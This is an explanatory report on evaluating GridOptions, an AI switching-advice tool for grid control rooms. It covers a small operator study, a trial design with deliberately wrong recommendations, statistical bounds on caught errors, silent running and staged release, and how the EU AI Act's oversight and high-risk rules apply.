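*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) reports an evaluation of GridOptions with eight senior operators, tested one at a time in the control room. Each filled in a questionnaire about AI tools and worked through 11 small tasks with GridOptions. Nobody failed a task. Four operators needed no help, two asked a question about the substation drawings at the end, and two needed help more often.

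Three of the eight then did a second session, in which they used the tool freely on a few larger tasks and filled in standard questionnaires on usability and workload. The researchers picked two of them for doing very well in the first session and the third for doing less well.

| Measure (0 to 100) | Operators | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 8 | 90 |
| Trust | 8 | 69.2 |
| Usability | 3 | 91.7 |
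| Workload (lower is better) | 3 | 0 |
| Match with the steps the designers expected | 3 | 100 |
| Similarity between operators | 3 | 99.3 |

These scores show that the operators could navigate the tool. Only the figures for task success and trust cover all eight operators. The others are weaker evidence because they come from three people, two of them chosen for their skill. If four of the eight had found the tool demanding, even a random choice of three would have missed all four one time in 14. A later version also couldn't improve on a workload score of zero.

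Operators followed the expected steps, except that they sometimes didn't open the drawing that shows the exact switching actions, because they already knew them. Skipping the drawing saves time if the plan is the one they remember, but they could miss an error if the plan has changed.

The biggest gap is that the operators never saw poor advice, as Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge. An operator who accepted every plan without reading it could have earned the same scores. The trust score doesn't fill this gap, because it mostly reflects attitudes to AI tools in general. To find out whether trust is calibrated, researchers have to vary the quality of the advice and see whether trust changes with it. The evaluation also involved no time pressure, and Viebahn and colleagues expect that a more stressful situation might produce different results.

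### A trial with wrong advice

The same eight operators could compare two displays in a simulator. The old display shows a plan and the line loadings it would produce. The new one adds the age of each important reading and the condition under which the plan would fail. Each operator spends half a day with each display and receives 20 recommendations, 15 good and 5 deliberately wrong.

The trial needs two sets of cases, X and Y, because people remember problems they have already solved. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* reports that the engineer in the ACAT trial solved one problem from memory, even though his attempts were on different days. He finished too quickly for the researchers to collect enough heart data. X and Y should contain the same kinds of error in different parts of the grid.

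| Operators | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Old display, set X | New display, set Y |
| 3 and 4 | Old display, set Y | New display, set X |
| 5 and 6 | New display, set X | Old display, set Y |
| 7 and 8 | New display, set Y | Old display, set X |

Each display comes first for half the operators and appears equally often with each set, so neither practice nor an easy set favours one display. But an operator who notices wrong plans in the first session will probably check more in the second, whichever display she has. The instructor should leave a few weeks between sessions and give no results until both are over. Comparing the first sessions separately also helps, although that leaves only four operators per display.

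For each recommendation, the simulator should record three things:

- *Checking time*, from the moment the plan appears until the decision, and which pages the operator opened.
- *Acceptance*, including changes to the plan, with separate totals for good and wrong advice.
- *Outcome*, from a replay that shows the cost and whether every line would stay within its limit after any single fault.

The ACAT researchers used a script to log each piece of equipment the engineer operated, its new setting, and when he reran the contingency analysis. They also added up how far the equipment was outside its limits. Both methods would work for testing displays and drills.

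Checking time is hard to interpret by itself. Operators may decide faster with the new display because it is clearer or because they are being careless, and counting the wrong plans they accept helps to tell which.

Drills need a different design because operators can't unlearn a drill before the next session. The instructor could test all eight operators, drill four of them, test everyone again, drill the other four and test everyone a third time. If the drill works, the first four should improve by the second test and do clearly better than the other four, who will only have had practice from taking the first test. Each test needs its own set of cases.

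### What forty caught errors prove

Suppose the operators catch all five seeded errors each with the new display. That makes 40 wrong plans and no acceptances, but it doesn't mean that they would never accept one. If they really accept a share *p* of wrong plans, the chance of catching 40 in a row is (1 − *p*)⁴⁰. The upper 95 per cent bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/40) = 7.2 per cent

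So even a perfect result is compatible with operators accepting about 7 per cent of such errors.

The calculation wrongly treats the 40 answers as unrelated. An operator who is alert that morning, or who always phones the substation, will probably catch all five errors she is shown. Statisticians describe this similarity with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if one person's answers are unrelated and 1 if each person catches either everything or nothing. They divide the number of answers by 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ, where *m* is the number of answers per person. With a ρ of 0.3, the 40 answers are equivalent to 40 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.3) ≈ 18 unrelated ones.

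| Trial in which nobody accepts an error | ρ | Worth this many unrelated answers | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 operators, 5 errors each | 0 | 40 | 7% |
| 8 operators, 5 errors each | 0.3 | 18 | 15% |
| 8 operators, 5 errors each | 1 | 8 | 31% |
| 8 operators, 20 errors each | 0.3 | 24 | 12% |
| 40 operators, 5 errors each | 0.3 | 91 | 3% |

Nobody knows the real value of ρ for grid operators, so 0.3 is an assumption. But the table shows that adding people helps much more than adding errors. Five system operators with eight users each could run the same trial and pool their results.

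The trial also can't be used to certify individual operators. An operator who catches five errors out of five might still accept up to 45 per cent of errors in the long run. The 40 answers concern only ten different errors, five from each set, so they are weak evidence about kinds of error that neither set contains.

A comparison between displays can be more informative, because each operator's results with one display are compared with her own results with the other. Suppose eight operators accept 12 of 40 wrong plans with the old display and 4 of 40 with the new one. Six do better with the new display and two do equally well with both. If the displays were equally good, the chance that all six would differ in the same direction would be 2 × (½)⁶, or about 3 per cent. If one of those six had done worse with the new display, the chance of a result at least that lopsided would be 22 per cent.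 One operator's bad morning can therefore determine whether the result looks convincing, so the company should decide beforehand what result it would act on.

### Fewer errors at a higher cost

The new display in this example has cut the number of accepted errors by two thirds. Suppose, however, that it also makes operators more suspicious of good plans, and that they needlessly reject 14 of 120 instead of 8. In real work, with one wrong plan in 200, 1,000 recommendations would then turn out like this:

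| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plans accepted (of 5) | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Good plans rejected (of 995) | 66 | 116 |
| Total cost | £963,000 | £1,261,000 |

The costs use the earlier invented figures of £200,000 for a wrong plan and £10,000 for a needless rejection. The new display catches more errors but costs about £300,000 more. It would pay for itself only if a wrong plan cost more than about £500,000.

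The trial is too small to settle this, because the rejection rate rose by 5 percentage points and the margin of error is about 7 points either way. Live work offers far more good recommendations. If eight operators each received 400 a year, split evenly between the two displays, the total would be 3,200 and the margin would shrink to about 2 points. Live logs are therefore better for measuring how often operators reject good advice, while the simulator is better for measuring how they handle wrong advice.

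### Running the tool silently

Before showing operators a new tool, the company can run it on live data and save its recommendations while the operators work as usual. Analysts later replay each recommendation to see whether it would have been safe and how much it would have cost.

Running the tool silently shows its error rate, and whether its confidence figures are calibrated, without any risk to the grid. It also supplies real errors to seed in the trial, which are better than invented ones because they show how this particular tool fails. If the tool makes ten recommendations a day and one in 200 is wrong, six months of silent running should yield about nine errors.

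The operators made their decisions during this period without advice, so the analysts can also see how often the tool's advice would have improved those decisions and how often it would have made them worse.

The analysts have to count repeats of the same recommendation as one. If nobody carries out a recommendation, the tool may repeat it every five minutes until the congestion ends, so one wrong plan can look like thirty. They should also ask the operators about plans that look good in the replay, since an operator may know of a repair crew or a faulty switch that is missing from the data.

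Silent running can't show how people respond to the advice, so a tool that passes still has to go through the trial with operators.

### Releasing it in stages

Swissgrid's operators used the Optimizer as an adviser before the company let it activate energy by itself. A switching tool could start with next-day plans, which operators have time to check, then move to same-day plans and finally to remedies after a line failure.

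The company should decide in advance when to move the tool forward or back a stage. For example, it might require operators to catch at least four fifths of the seeded errors in their latest drill before the next stage begins. If an operator accepts even one plan that leaves a line exposed to an overload, the company could move the tool back a stage until someone finds the cause. A major software update should first run silently for a few weeks.

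Throughout, the log has to link the advice, the action and the reason. A useful entry might read:

| Record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Advice | Open the coupler at North at 07:00. Software version 3.2, oldest reading 4 minutes. |
| Action | Rejected after 6 minutes. Operator opened the maintenance log. |
| Reason | Crew working at North |

The rejection in this entry was sensible, and it shows that the developers should connect the tool to the maintenance log. Operators who think their managers will use such entries against them may accept doubtful plans to avoid explaining themselves, so the company and its staff should agree on who can see the names.

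### What the EU AI Act requires

Unlike the NERC and EU rules on operator training, the EU's AI Act addresses automation bias, in an article on human oversight of "high-risk" systems.

The current text is on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The company that supplies the system (the provider) must enable the people who oversee it "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. The article specifically mentions systems that give recommendations. The provider must also enable them to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. The article doesn't mention the risk of rejecting good advice.

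According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the company that uses the system, called the deployer, must separately assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, tell workers about it before using it, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Six months is short for testing displays and drills, because an operator would see only about one wrong recommendation in that time at the error rate assumed for the drills.

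Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe responsibility for automation bias as asymmetrically divided between providers and deployers. This division is harder to apply when a system operator builds its own tool, as TenneT did. Eurelectric, the European electricity industry association, has asked the European Commission to confirm whether a company that uses a high-risk system internally becomes both provider and deployer.

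An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties. The National Law Review reports that the starting date for critical infrastructure moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) adds that the new date is fixed, regardless of when technical standards are ready.

The act covers systems in service before that date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. GridOptions could therefore stay outside it for years, even if it counted as high-risk. High-risk systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. That deadline could affect state-owned system operators if the law treats them as public authorities.

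### Whether a dispatch recommender is high-risk

An AI system for electricity supply is high-risk if it is a "safety component". The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), published in May, apply this term only to systems that directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure and are used by a company that a member state has identified as critical. Systems that are "merely supportive, informational, organisational or optimisation-oriented" don't qualify. Eurelectric had asked the Commission to leave out supportive algorithms.

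None of the examples is a tool that recommends switching or redispatch, but several come close:

| System | High-risk in the draft? |
|---|---|
| Detects anomalies to support decisions on critical functions such as grid stability | Yes |
| Detects anomalies that an operator then checks | No |
| Warns the control room of a likely outage, so that operators can switch loads | No |
| Forecasts imbalances under human supervision, though errors could affect grid stability | No |

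The first two are hard to tell apart. On balance, the draft suggests that a recommender whose plans an operator can reject is not high-risk, especially if an independent safety system backs it up. The case for calling a tool a safety component is stronger when operators depend on it to detect dangerous overloads. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page repeats the same examples and still refers readers to the draft.

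According to the draft, a system like the one in the outage example only adds to the operator's options, and a false warning creates no outage. This reasoning has a serious weakness because it assumes that the operator will notice when the system is wrong. An operator with automation bias may switch loads because of a false warning, or overlook a problem because no warning came. The draft therefore exempts the tool partly because a person is present, although the rule is intended partly to protect against that person's over-reliance.

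### Evidence of oversight

A system operator may want to meet the requirements anyway, in case the final guidelines differ or its tool changes. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has a *Human oversight guideline*.

*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists the evidence deployers need: a named reviewer, that person's authority to decide, the events that trigger an intervention, the route for escalating a problem, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. According to IAPP, an organisational chart is not enough. For a switching tool, the reviewer could be the operator on duty, and an outdated reading or a disagreement with the contingency analysis could trigger an intervention.

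These documents show who should intervene, but not whether that person would notice an error. A company could also argue that a staff memo makes operators "aware" of automation bias, but most students who were given only a warning still missed the first fault their aid failed to report. Results from the seeded-error trial would be stronger evidence, particularly if the company keeps the cases, the software version and each operator's decisions so an inspector can check the totals. GridOptions' trust score of 69.2 would be weak evidence, because it doesn't show what any of the eight operators would do with a bad plan.
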